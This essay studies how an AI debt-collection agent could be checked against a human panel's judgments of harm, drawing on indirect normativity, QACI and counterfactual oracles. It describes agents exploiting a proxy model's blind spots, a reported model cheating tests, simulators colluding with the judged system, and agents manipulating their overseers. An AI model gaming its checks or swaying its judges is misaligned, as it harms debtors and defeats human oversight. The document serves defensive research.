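The reply offered two partial solutions. The first applies to some questions, which people can answer better with larger teams, more expertise or more time. The lender could draw messages from μ, give each one to the panel for two minutes and to a team of debt advisers and psychologists for two days, and count the disagreements. The second was to choose ε by its effect on useful work. The lender would raise ε until the protocol started to block such work, then lower it a little. The researchers conceded that this second solution was not ideal.

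The expensive review would catch mistakes from haste or ignorance but miss any blind spot that the experts share with the panel, and shared blind spots are the reason to worry about systematic error. Setting ε by what the lender can afford fixes how much error the lender is protected against, but it doesn't measure the panel's true error rate, which could be higher.

Spencer's method needs no correct answers, but it doesn't meet the objection because it gives a lower limit on the error rate and the lender needs an upper one. If two groups agree on 77% of messages, and any dependence between them makes them agree more often, their average error rate is probably at least 13%. That could show the lender that an assumed ε of 1% is false, but even complete agreement could not show that it is true, because groups that make the same errors also agree.

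The commenter worried more broadly that people may give confused answers to kinds of questions they have never considered, or need a long time to think, and that AI systems could produce such questions faster than anyone can think them through. One of the researchers answered that a protocol can decline to answer outside the range where judges have proved reliable. He compared this to physics, where people began to see the limits of Newtonian theory long before anyone had a better one. The commenter replied that nobody can formally describe the range in which our moral and philosophical ideas are right.

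For a debt agent, the researcher's position seems workable. If a message is unlike any the panel has judged, the lender can treat it as harmful until the panel has considered it at length. The lender will lose some useful messages and sometimes misjudge which ones are "unlike" the earlier ones, but debt collection does not constantly require new kinds of messages.

### What counts as a mistake

All of this assumes that a verdict can be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. If the panel's vote defines harm, as the scorer's ruling defines the score in Hart's "scorer's discretion", the panel's error rate is zero. A panel of 101 would then be no more accurate than a panel of 15, because each panel's own vote would define harm.

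Even on that reading, people can make mistakes in the procedure. Spencer separates two meanings of a correct verdict. In the procedural sense, a jury is right to acquit a guilty defendant if the prosecution has not proved its case. In the omniscient sense, the correct verdict is the one an impartial observer with perfect information would reach, so the acquittal is wrong. Suppose a debtor's file wrongly lists £4,000 in savings, and the panel clears a demand for immediate payment. The verdict is procedurally correct, but the debtor may miss the rent because of it.

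The lender could also define the correct verdict as the one most adults in the country would reach if they each studied the case as the panel does. The errors of a panel chosen by lottery are then sampling errors. If 60% of adults would find a message harmful, a random panel of 15, voting separately, would still clear it 21% of the time. The lender can measure this version of ε by convening more panels and seeing how often they differ. But it measures how well 15 people represent the public, and the public can be wrong about harm. It also leaves out the disagreements between social groups that contribute to the 60% figure.

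So there is a trade-off between a measurable error rate and one that concerns harm itself. A lender that reports a low error rate should have to say which it means.

### Training a model to predict the panel

A predictive model of the panel estimates how the panel would judge a message, so that the lender can use it in place of the panel. The lender trains the model on some of the messages the panel has judged and tests it on the rest. The model can then estimate the panel's judgment of all 10,000 messages a day.

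Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed a version called jury learning for tasks such as detecting abusive comments online. Their system models each person who labelled the training data, selects some of them for a simulated jury, and predicts how they would vote. The choice of jurors matters, since the diverse juries that practitioners assembled changed 14% of the classifications.

By predicting individual votes, the debt lender could tell a message that the panel would probably condemn 15 to 0 from one that could go 8 to 7 either way, and send the close cases to the real panel. This catches mistakes only when the model's prediction is uncertain. If the model is as consistent in its mistakes as the small language model in the Logitext experiments, many of its wrong predictions will look as certain as its correct ones, and the lender will not send those messages to the real panel.

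Buhl and colleagues separate two claims that a developer would have to support: that the human judges' systematic error is limited, and that the model's systematic error in simulating those judges is also limited. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two error rates together bound how often the model is wrong about harm, provided both refer to the same distribution of messages. If the panel misjudges 3% of messages and the model disagrees with the panel on 2%, the model is wrong on at most 5% of messages and at least 1%, the minimum occurring if every disagreement corrects a panel error. Comparing the model with new panel verdicts measures only the 2% disagreement rate.

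Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the model that simulates human judgment might deliberately misrepresent it, perhaps in collusion with the system it is supposed to judge. They would try to show that the model is not capable of this, but leave open whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable model.

### What 3,000 clean verdicts establish

The lender can use random samples to limit either the rate of harmful messages or the rate at which the model departs from the panel. Suppose a fraction p of messages are harmful, and the panel judges n random ones. The chance that it finds no harmful message is (1 − p)^n. To get a limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives roughly

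p ≈ 3 / n

With n = 3,000, this gives the earlier limit of one harmful message in a thousand. Judging that many messages takes 1,500 person-hours at 30 person-minutes per verdict. The same calculation limits how often the model disagrees with the panel. If the model matches the panel on all 3,000 messages, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 0.1%. If it differs on 10 of them, the limit rises to about 0.57%.

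The limit applies only to the distribution that the lender sampled from, so it no longer applies if the agent changes or if the lender buys debts owed by a different kind of borrower. When the lender uses the sample to test the model, the limit also applies only if the lender has not used those messages to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

The limit also covers only harm that the panel recognises. If the panel condemns half of all harmful messages, 3,000 clean verdicts limit the true rate of harm to 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The verdicts place no limit on any kind of harm that the panel never recognises.

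A useless model can also have a high rate of agreement with the panel. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful. A model that answers "harmless" to everything agrees with the panel 99.9% of the time. A random test of 3,000 messages contains about three harmful ones, and a model that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of harmful messages, at 95% confidence. To show that the model misses fewer than 1%, the lender would need to test it on about 300 harmful messages, and it would have to catch every one. Finding 300 by random sampling would take about 300,000 verdicts, or 150,000 person-hours.

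The lender could instead have people write harmful messages for the test. That would be far cheaper, but the result would apply only to the kinds of harm those people thought of.

### How an agent finds the model's mistakes

A model that passes these tests can still fail once an agent uses it to choose messages. Suppose the agent writes several candidate messages for each debtor, discards any that the model predicts the panel would condemn, and sends the one most likely to bring in money. Suppose also that one candidate in 10,000 is a harmful message that the model misclassifies as harmless. A random sample of 3,000 candidates would contain no such message 74% of the time. Yet these messages may be the most likely to bring in money, since frightened people often pay.

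If the agent writes one candidate per debtor, it sends such a message to one debtor in 10,000. If it writes 1,000 candidates and sends the most profitable one that the model allows, it sends such a message to 9.5% of debtors, and with 10,000 candidates, to 63%. The model's error rate over all candidates is still one in 10,000, but its mistakes are heavily over-represented among the most profitable messages it allows.

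Training can have the same effect without anyone writing out the candidates. If the lender rewards the agent for payments and penalises it for messages that the model predicts the panel would condemn, the agent gradually learns to write messages that bring in payments and avoid the penalty, without needing to understand that the model is mistaken.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that agents trained against the same reward model, which scores outputs during training, inherit its systematic biases. If the lender trained a second agent on the same predictive model to check the first, both would tend to overlook the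 same messages.

Bowkis and colleagues cite measurements consistent with their argument, though they ran no experiment themselves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Software tests are a proxy for working software, much as a predictive model is a proxy for the panel.

The best defence is probably to sample the messages that the agent actually sends. If the panel judges 300 random ones each week and finds none harmful, fewer than about 1% of that week's messages were harmful in a way the panel can recognise. This takes 150 person-hours a week. In the example with 1,000 candidates per debtor, the sample would contain about 28 harmful messages, so the lender would discover the problem that week, but only after the agent had sent about 6,650 harmful messages out of 70,000.

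Buhl and colleagues use a similar routine, in which the developer keeps retraining the agent while it is in use. They say this works only where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, then argue that so few errors by their research agent, which is confined to an offline data centre, could not cause unacceptable harm. A debt agent, by contrast, writes directly to people, and one message can do lasting harm to its reader.

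Retraining also changes which errors remain. Each week the lender adds the panel's new verdicts to the model's training data, and the model learns to catch some of the agent's harmful messages that it had been letting through. If the model eventually matches the panel almost perfectly, most of the harmful messages that still get through will be ones the panel itself would clear.

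## Specifications that refer to idealised deliberation

Real panels are hurried, ill-informed and prone to shared blind spots, so some authors would have the specification refer instead to the conclusions people would reach with far more time, information and help. Nobody ever runs this idealised deliberation, but the specification refers to its hypothetical outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

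### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed an early version in 1952. In his ideal observer theory, an action is wrong if any ideal observer would disapprove of it. According to an online summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer must know every non-moral fact, be able to vividly picture every experience, have no personal stake, be dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise be a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because a definition of wrongness would be circular if it relied on somebody who already knew what was wrong. A clause that calls for "fifteen people with sound judgment about harm" is circular in the same way. But it is hard to predict how Firth's observer would react to a debt reminder, because nobody knows what it is like to grasp everything the reminder does to everyone it affects.

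Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts from actual people. An AI system would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*), then act on the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the same idea using reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. The AI system would compare all the equilibria that humanity might reach and rewrite its own code to match whatever had the most coherent support among them. If extrapolated people disagreed about the truthful message that mentions court, the lender would still need a voting rule.

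A verifier can't use either idea as it stands, since "knew more" and "dispassionate" are no more precise than "harmful". Two later proposals were attempts to replace such words with mathematics.

### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built a definition out of one person and one imaginary computer. The discussion under his announcement, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, shows how the parts fit together:

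1. Researchers record a volunteer's brain in great detail. Let J be the simplest program that reproduces the recordings. A search through all possible programs would find it, but nobody has to carry out the search, because the recordings already determine the result.
2. Let E be an environment in which J sits at the terminal of a computer with unlimited speed and memory. A mathematical definition of such a machine is easy to write. Christiano suggested a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
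3. J deliberates for as long as it takes and then outputs a number, U. The AI system's goal is to make U as large as possible.

The AI system can affect U because the volunteer, with unlimited computing power, can simulate the real world, watch what the AI system does there, and choose the number accordingly. The volunteer therefore doesn't have to write down a theory of value in advance. One participant in the discussion pointed out that this works only if the volunteer is reasonably clever, and that nobody knows how clever the volunteer must be.

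Another participant objected that a person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might become ill or resentful, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the volunteer could use the computer to create a very pleasant place to live and a community to work with, including copies of other people. The volunteer might also accidentally start a program that never ends, and so never output a number. Limiting each program to, say, a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted the volunteer to eventually be able to run computations of any length.

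Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the definition was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. In the announcement he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets people make concrete objections. He later singled out two problems. An AI could be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. And people in circumstances so unlike real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

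### A file with a different question in it

In the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, a person opens a computer file containing a question at the start of some interval, perhaps a week, and saves a file containing an answer at the end. The definition, which needs no brain recordings, refers to the answer that this person would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* (2023).

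Leake and Persson worked at the research group Orthogonal, which explains in *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* why it builds the definition on files. Defining a goal about diamonds requires identifying diamonds in a mathematical model of physics, whatever the correct physics turns out to be. The group thinks a string of bits that a human has caused to exist is easier to identify.

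The definition works in five steps:

1. Treat the world as a computation that begins in some initial state and runs forward. Since nobody knows which computation produces our world, the formula covers all of them and gives each a weight.
2. Locate the question file. This requires a pair of programs, one that splits a state of the world into the file's bits and everything else, and one that puts the two back together. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. Two large records, one from before the question file existed and one from after, help to identify the right world and the right moment.
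3. Use the second program to combine "everything else" with a new question of the same length. The result is a world that differs from ours only in the contents of one file.
4. Run that world forward and search its later states for an answer file, using another pair of programs.
5. Read the answer. If the search finds several candidates, each has a weight, and one can take the heaviest.

A whole world contains so much data that the word "harmless" will appear in it somewhere. Leake and Persson therefore require the answer file to include a long tag calculated from both the answer and the new question. Data that spells out an answer by chance will almost never have the right tag next to it.

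In the original proposal, the new question is something like "return a good scoring of actions", and the answer is a mathematical function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI system looks for an action that it expects to score well. The answer can also contain further queries, so a person who runs out of time can write notes and refer to the answer they would have given if those notes had been in the file on the first day. Repeating this can extend a week of work to centuries, although no one lives through more than a week of it.

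### Adapting QACI to the debt agent

The debt lender needs verdicts on messages rather than scores for whole futures. Christiano discusses a similar choice in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, where he compares using his judgment after idealised reflection to define the value of a world with using it to define the value of an action. He suggests that actions may be easier to judge, because judging a whole world could require becoming a very different person, while "actions are close to home". The deliberators must still work out what an action will lead to, but they only need to be as wise as the AI system, because a consequence that the system cannot anticipate could not have guided its choice.

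Suppose, then, that the fifteen panel members open the question file together and have a week to answer. Write Q(x) for the heaviest answer when the file contains x. The clause in the specification becomes:

H(m, c) = 0 if Q("Is message m harmful to its recipient in context c?") = "harmless"; otherwise H(m, c) = 1.

If the search returns nonsense or finds no answer, the message counts as harmful. A working week gives the panel 600 person-hours for one message instead of half an hour, and 1,000 linked weeks give it 600,000. The members could consult debt advisers, follow up similar borrowers and argue about what they found. Nobody actually does this work, so the lender pays nothing for it but also never learns the verdict.

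### Guarantees that rest on estimates

Q is defined mathematically, except for a few details that Leake and Persson left open. Once those are settled, "the deliberators would clear this message" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and a verifier could in principle prove it. In practice, no computer could simulate even one week of a world, and nobody knows a shortcut, so the verifier has to take an estimate of the verdict as a premise.

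The guarantee should account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a harmful message is at most 0.1% if all the estimates are right, and there is a 10% chance that the estimate is wrong for at least one message the agent sends. The lender can then claim only that the chance of a harmful message is at most 10.1%. Proving a bound lower than 0.1% would hardly change this figure.

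Defenders of indirect normativity answer that one can reason about a process without running it. Someone who can't predict any move in a chess game can still be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. Christiano similarly expected an AI system to know that his volunteer would disapprove of torture, and a lender can be confident that the deliberators would condemn a threat against a debtor's child. But the real panel also condemns such a threat, and the idealised clause improves on the panel only where the deliberators would disagree with it. Estimates of what the deliberators would conclude are least reliable in those cases.

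One participant in the 2012 discussion argued that even the easy estimates depend on knowledge from outside the definition. Suppose the formal text contains only a hash, or short fingerprint, of the brain recordings. The text still determines the same volunteer, because an unlimited search could recover the recordings from the hash, but no real system could learn anything about the volunteer from it. A human reader would still expect the volunteer to condemn torture, from knowing what people are like. Christiano replied that an AI system could use people's understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The participant thought it implausible that an early system could form a usable model of a person, and wondered how anybody would answer its questions about "torture" without a formal definition of the word.

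The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2012, because language models have learned a great deal about people from their writing, and a lender can already train a model to predict a panel's judgments. But nobody has a record of what fifteen people concluded about a text message after deliberating for 1,000 weeks, so there are no examples for training a model to predict such conclusions.

That also rules out the easy ways of checking. A regulator can spot-check predictions of the real panel, but cannot ask the idealised deliberators even one question. The regulator could give real experts two weeks with some of the messages and count how often they overturn the two-minute verdict. If they overturn 5%, and another two months of work changes only 1% more, longer deliberation might change very little. This would be useful evidence, but it requires extrapolating from two months to twenty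 years.

An episode outline from the research group Forethought includes the related question of whether anyone could tell that an AI was better than humans at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own competence. A regulator would have the same trouble with a model that estimates the idealised verdicts. The model adds little when its estimates match the regulator's own judgment, but if it predicts that wise deliberators would condemn an ordinary reminder, the regulator can't easily tell whether this is an insight or a mistake.

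A sceptic in the 2012 discussion thought that real people should do the thinking themselves, and compared Christiano's plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since the deliberation in Christiano's plan is hypothetical and nobody has to build the place where it happens. For a debt agent, though, the sceptic is probably right, because real people could spend two weeks judging the fifty most common kinds of message and produce verdicts that an auditor can read.

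### Whether the formula picks out the right people

Even perfect estimates would be useless if the formula referred to someone other than the volunteer, or to no one at all. The simplest program that reproduces a volunteer's brain recordings might model the scanner as well as the brain, or might resemble the volunteer only while they are in the scanner. More recordings would help, but none could show how the volunteer would use an unlimited computer.

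QACI's search for the files can go wrong. An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that the programs that extract a file would return garbage in the immense majority of other worlds. The hope is that the cases where they work would outweigh the noise. Under the lender's clause, garbage would not break the guarantee, because anything other than "harmless" counts as harmful, but an agent might be left with very few messages it could send.

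A well-formed answer from the wrong source is more dangerous. Leake and Persson worry that attackers could create their own copies of the file for the search to find instead. As a defence, they make the formula prefer the match closest in time. They also note an unsolved problem with the tags. Calculating a tag is supposed to take so much computation that only the real computer in the story does it. If one of the search programs could calculate tags itself, it could produce a correctly tagged "harmless" without anybody having considered the message. They hope to find a more formal way to exclude this.

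A lender would have no obvious way to notice such a failure. When a real panel misjudges a message, a debtor may complain and the panel can look again. If Q refers to the wrong thing, the verifier's proof is still valid, because the proof is about whatever Q refers to. Soundness depends on whether the formula matches a group of people, which nobody can test by running the formula.

Finding the right people guarantees only that the result reflects what they want. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges that if the people in the interval wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, an AI system that followed QACI would do so. The choice of deliberators therefore matters as much as it does for a real panel.

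### How the deliberation begins

Firth's observer has no history, but Christiano's volunteer and the QACI panel deliberate from a particular starting point, and their early choices may affect the result. A participant in the 2012 discussion warned that the process could be chaotic, with small initial differences growing into large ones. The volunteer has to design a whole environment from nothing, each decision influences the next, and the work might change the volunteer's character much as an untested psychedelic drug could. The same participant noted how tempting it would be to procrastinate. The volunteer could, for example, ask the computer for attractive company on the first day and never get to the ethical questions. Someone else thought one person could not possibly found a productive society while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting.

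Christiano added that anyone who found a computer with apparently infinite power would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and he expected this to change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Members of a QACI panel could make the same discovery. If they know what the real file contains, they could infer from a question about a debtor's text message that they are not in the real world. Another participant feared that deliberators who came to see selfishness as the right morality would write a goal that favoured themselves over real people. The lender's clause limits this risk because it lets the deliberators decide only whether a message counts as harmful, although they could still answer carelessly.

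QACI's short intervals avoid the effects of spending twenty years alone at a terminal, since each week begins with the same people in the same familiar office. But the notes pass from week to week, so a mistaken conclusion in week 3 can affect the next 997 weeks.

The lender could make the clause more cautious by listing several starting points, such as different briefing papers, first speakers and weeks of the year. A message would then count as harmless only if the deliberations from every starting point ended in "harmless". This is close to Firth's requirement that all ideal observers would react in the same way, and to Yudkowsky's reliance on wishes that converge. However, the rule can reject many harmless messages. If each of 20 deliberations has an independent 5% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless message, all 20 will clear it only 36% of the time. The rule also doesn't correct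 a bias that all the starting points share.

### Deliberators who compete for status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts that people's moral views come mainly from reasoning. Dai raised this with June Ku, who has proposed a mathematical definition of ethics, in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*. Dai thinks people's fundamental norms determine little of their moral opinions, and that their surroundings determine much of the rest, especially the status games they take part in. In a status game, people compete for standing within a group, for example by showing more devotion than others to its values. Some of these games reward people for refusing to reconsider, so Dai asked how an extrapolation of people's views would treat those who want to freeze theirs.

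*Wei Dai's Shortform* adds that the vast majority of people are playing such games and do not care about working out what is right through careful philosophy. In one extreme case, some people in imperial China cut flesh from their own bodies to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent, and others held them up as models of filial devotion. Each step towards such a custom can feel like moral progress to the people who take it.

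If the deliberators in the debt agent example gained standing by being strict about promises, they might conclude, after 1,000 weeks of outdoing one another, that publicly shaming a debtor does the debtor good. A group that competed over compassion might decide that any payment reminder is cruel. Both groups would have had plenty of time and information, and more time might only have increased their disagreement.

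Ku replied that her theory avoids the problem and that Christiano's has it in a worse form. Christiano's proposal would simulate an entire person, with all of that person's biases as well as their reasoning. Ku asked how anyone would know whether the simulated people were growing wiser, stagnating in their moral blind spots, or going subtly insane in unprecedented circumstances. Her proposal would identify the decision process that a brain implements, pick out the standards a person implicitly relies on when reflecting, and work out only what follows from those standards by correct reasoning. This would exclude, for example, a conclusion that someone adopted to impress the neighbours.

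Ku's method works only if there is a correct way to separate reasoning from bias. When somebody becomes stricter about debt after talking to strict friends, the friends may have given them a good argument or just a reason to conform, and the person's behaviour often fits both explanations. Ku's method looks at causal processes in the brain as well as behaviour, which should help, but it relies on a particular theory of what moral judgments are. Dai was not convinced by that theory and liked that Christiano's approach assumes less. Ku's definition also assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so it is no easier to check than the other two.

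Christiano's approach has some defences against status games. The deliberators can read about them in their briefing papers before they begin. They could vote in secret, work in separate groups, or keep individual views anonymous. People who feel secure may also have less need to compete. The volunteer at the terminal starts with nobody to impress, but building a community to remedy loneliness would bring the competition back.

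Dai thinks that precautions like these leave the main problem unsolved. People don't agree on the right way to deliberate about values, and finding a method convincing enough for everyone to accept would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should be done. People also have little incentive to look for one, because admitting that they hold their values partly for status would lower their status.

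For many debt messages, the lender doesn't need such a breakthrough. Whether a certain phrase drives people to payday lenders is mostly a factual question, and deliberators with more time would probably answer it better whatever games they were playing. But how much distress a lender may cause to collect a debt is a different kind of question, and Dai's worry applies fully to it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) includes a later version of indirect normativity that refers to real people. An AI system keeps them safe while they decide what they want, and they judge futures close to their own lives. Their judgments should be easier to predict than the conclusions of a hypothetical volunteer with an infinite computer. They would still play status games, as people do now. They would also lack the volunteer's isolation, because the AI system would be acting in the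 same world as the people whose judgment defines its goal.

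## When those being judged can influence the judges

One member of the debt panel may owe the lender money, another may have a brother who does, and all of them read files about the agent's conversations. The agent's messages can therefore change the panel's idea of harm as well as give the panel something to judge.

V(m, c, z) is the verdict on message m in context c when the panel's attitudes are z. If harm is whatever the sitting panel would condemn, the specification requires V(m, c, z) = 0 for every message the agent sends. The agent can achieve this by changing the message or by changing the panel's attitudes. For example, the panel might currently condemn the sentence "We would hate to have to ring you at work". One agent never writes it, while another sends slightly milder versions for a year, until the panel takes such sentences for ordinary reminders, and then starts to use it.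 A verifier can prove that both agents meet the specification.

A more accurate world model doesn't solve this problem. If the model correctly predicts that the panel will have softened by the day the agent sends the message, the verifier can use that prediction to prove that the second agent meets its specification.

The problem is worst when the harm is manipulation, which leaves much less evidence outside people's heads than an unaffordable repayment plan does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons. A debtor whom the agent has manipulated may well call the conversation helpful, and a manipulated panel will tend to clear the messages that manipulated it.

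Looking for suspicious phrases is only a partial check. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### The path to cut

A causal diagram shows where the trouble enters. Each arrow means that one thing affects another, and each X marks an arrow that the lender would like to remove:

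```
             +---> case file ------------------+
             |                                 v
messages ----+--X--> panel's attitudes ---> verdict ---> reward
             |               ^                             ^
             |               X                             |
             +---> debtors' reactions ---> payments -------+
```

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to tell from such a diagram what an agent can have an incentive to control. For a single decision, this is anything that lies on a chain of arrows from the decision to the agent's reward. The panel's attitudes lie on two such chains, because messages can reach them directly or through debtors who talk to their neighbours.

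The case file has to remain a path of influence on the panel, since the panel cannot judge a message without learning what it said. Unfortunately, if a debtor doesn't notice the pressure in a message, a panellist may not notice it either.

### How far AI systems shift people's judgments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models trying to persuade them. One version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

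*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims.

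A panel could be vulnerable to persuasion of this strength. Suppose it would condemn a message by 9 votes to 6, and each of the nine has an independent 48% chance of changing sides after such a conversation. The panel would then clear the message 97% of the time. Even if all 15 initially condemned the message, the panel would clear it 44% of the time. These figures probably overstate the danger, because people may hold firmer views about threats than about the ten policy issues in the experiments, and a sensible lender would not let the agent argue with panellists for 15 minutes.

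The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But that effect came from brief, isolated conversations, and a debt agent may write to the same people every week.

These experiments measured opinions, but a panellist's vote is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, and that the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. A lender that surveys panellists' opinions could therefore miss a change in how they vote.

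Moral judgments seem to shift too, though the evidence comes from smaller samples. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed rules or from overall consequences. Their judgments moved towards the chatbot's theory, and most of the shift remained two weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants changed their moral ratings without noticing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

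### Sealing the panel off

The most obvious remedy is to keep the agent away from the panel. The lender could exclude anyone who has dealt with the agent, have outsiders write the case files, and forbid the agent to comment on its own messages. Since persuasion fades, the lender could still accept people whose last contact with the agent was at least ten months ago.

Sealing the panel off from the agent protects its independence but leaves it less informed. The people who have dealt with the agent are mostly in debt, so excluding them brings back the blind spots of a panel without debtors. The isolation will also be incomplete, because an agent that writes to a hundred thousand people can change what everybody else regards as normal.

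If the agent has to supply some of the context itself, the lender can restrict how it does so. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an AI system that can only answer questions, which they call an Oracle (here the word means the AI system, not the panel). In their low-bandwidth design, the Oracle must choose from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. The debt agent could likewise tick boxes for "missed two payments" or "asked for more time" instead of writing a summary, though anything without a box would go unreported. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that answers that are safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination, which matters here because a panel sees a great many files.

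Shorter messages alone would not stop an AI system from influencing its judges. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching, but it still matched them, and they shifted opinion by 9.7 points.

Warning people about manipulation may do more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. With the warnings, participants moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without them. The lender could add similar notes to case files, but a panel that relies on them might read less carefully when the software doesn't recognise a message's tactic.

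### Verdicts from a world without the agent

The specification could also refer to what the panel would have said if the agent had not acted. This resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, which they developed to prevent self-fulfilling predictions.

In one experiment, an Oracle predicts the profits of fictional companies, and investors react to its predictions. A company that would have earned 6 without any prediction earns 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times whatever the Oracle predicts. If the Oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8. An Oracle scored on how closely its published prediction matches the actual profit would do best to predict 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have caused much of the profit.

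The counterfactual Oracle works like this:

1. The Oracle writes down an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system waits for the true value F, then gives the Oracle a reward that is higher the closer o is to F, such as −(F − o)².
3. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets no reward and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer.

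The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer stays hidden. In the experiment, its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because publication still changed the profits.

The lender could use this method directly on a predictive model of the panel. Suppose the panel votes on 300 messages a week and sees the model's prediction each time. If the lender rewards the model for matching the votes, the model can earn more reward by swaying them. The lender could instead hide the prediction on 30 random messages and score the model only on those, though the model would then learn from 30 verdicts a week rather than 300. The lender must also not show the panel a second model's prediction in those 30 cases because, as Armstrong and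 O'Rourke explain, the first model could anticipate the replacement, and its answer would no longer predict how the panel votes when it sees no prediction.

Applied to the agent itself, the clause would be:

H(m, c) = V(m, c, z₀), where z₀ is the attitudes the panel would have had if the agent had sent nothing.

Nobody can observe z₀ directly, but the lender could approximate it by switching the agent off in a few randomly chosen towns and drawing the panel from their residents. It would have to pay human collectors there, and opinions would still spread from one town to another. More importantly, these panellists would have no experience of what the agent does. If debtors elsewhere came to dread Friday nights because of its messages, people in the agent-free towns would know only what they read in the file.

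*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the erasures happen only inside the model the AI system uses for planning. The lender then wouldn't need to hide real answers or switch the agent off anywhere, but the guarantee would depend on how well the model describes a world that nobody has seen.

### Rewards that ignore one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes what the agent learns to maximise. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A panel's attitudes fit that description well. The method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed in some default way, whatever the agent actually did to it.

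One of their examples is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent would push the person in and take the short way. If the reward is instead calculated as though the person stays on the path even when pushed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A debt agent with this kind of reward would adapt to a panel whose views had changed, but would have no reason to change those views itself.

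The method removes the agent's incentive to influence the panel, but the agent can still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift. A lender's panel could likewise soften even if the agent has no motive to soften it.

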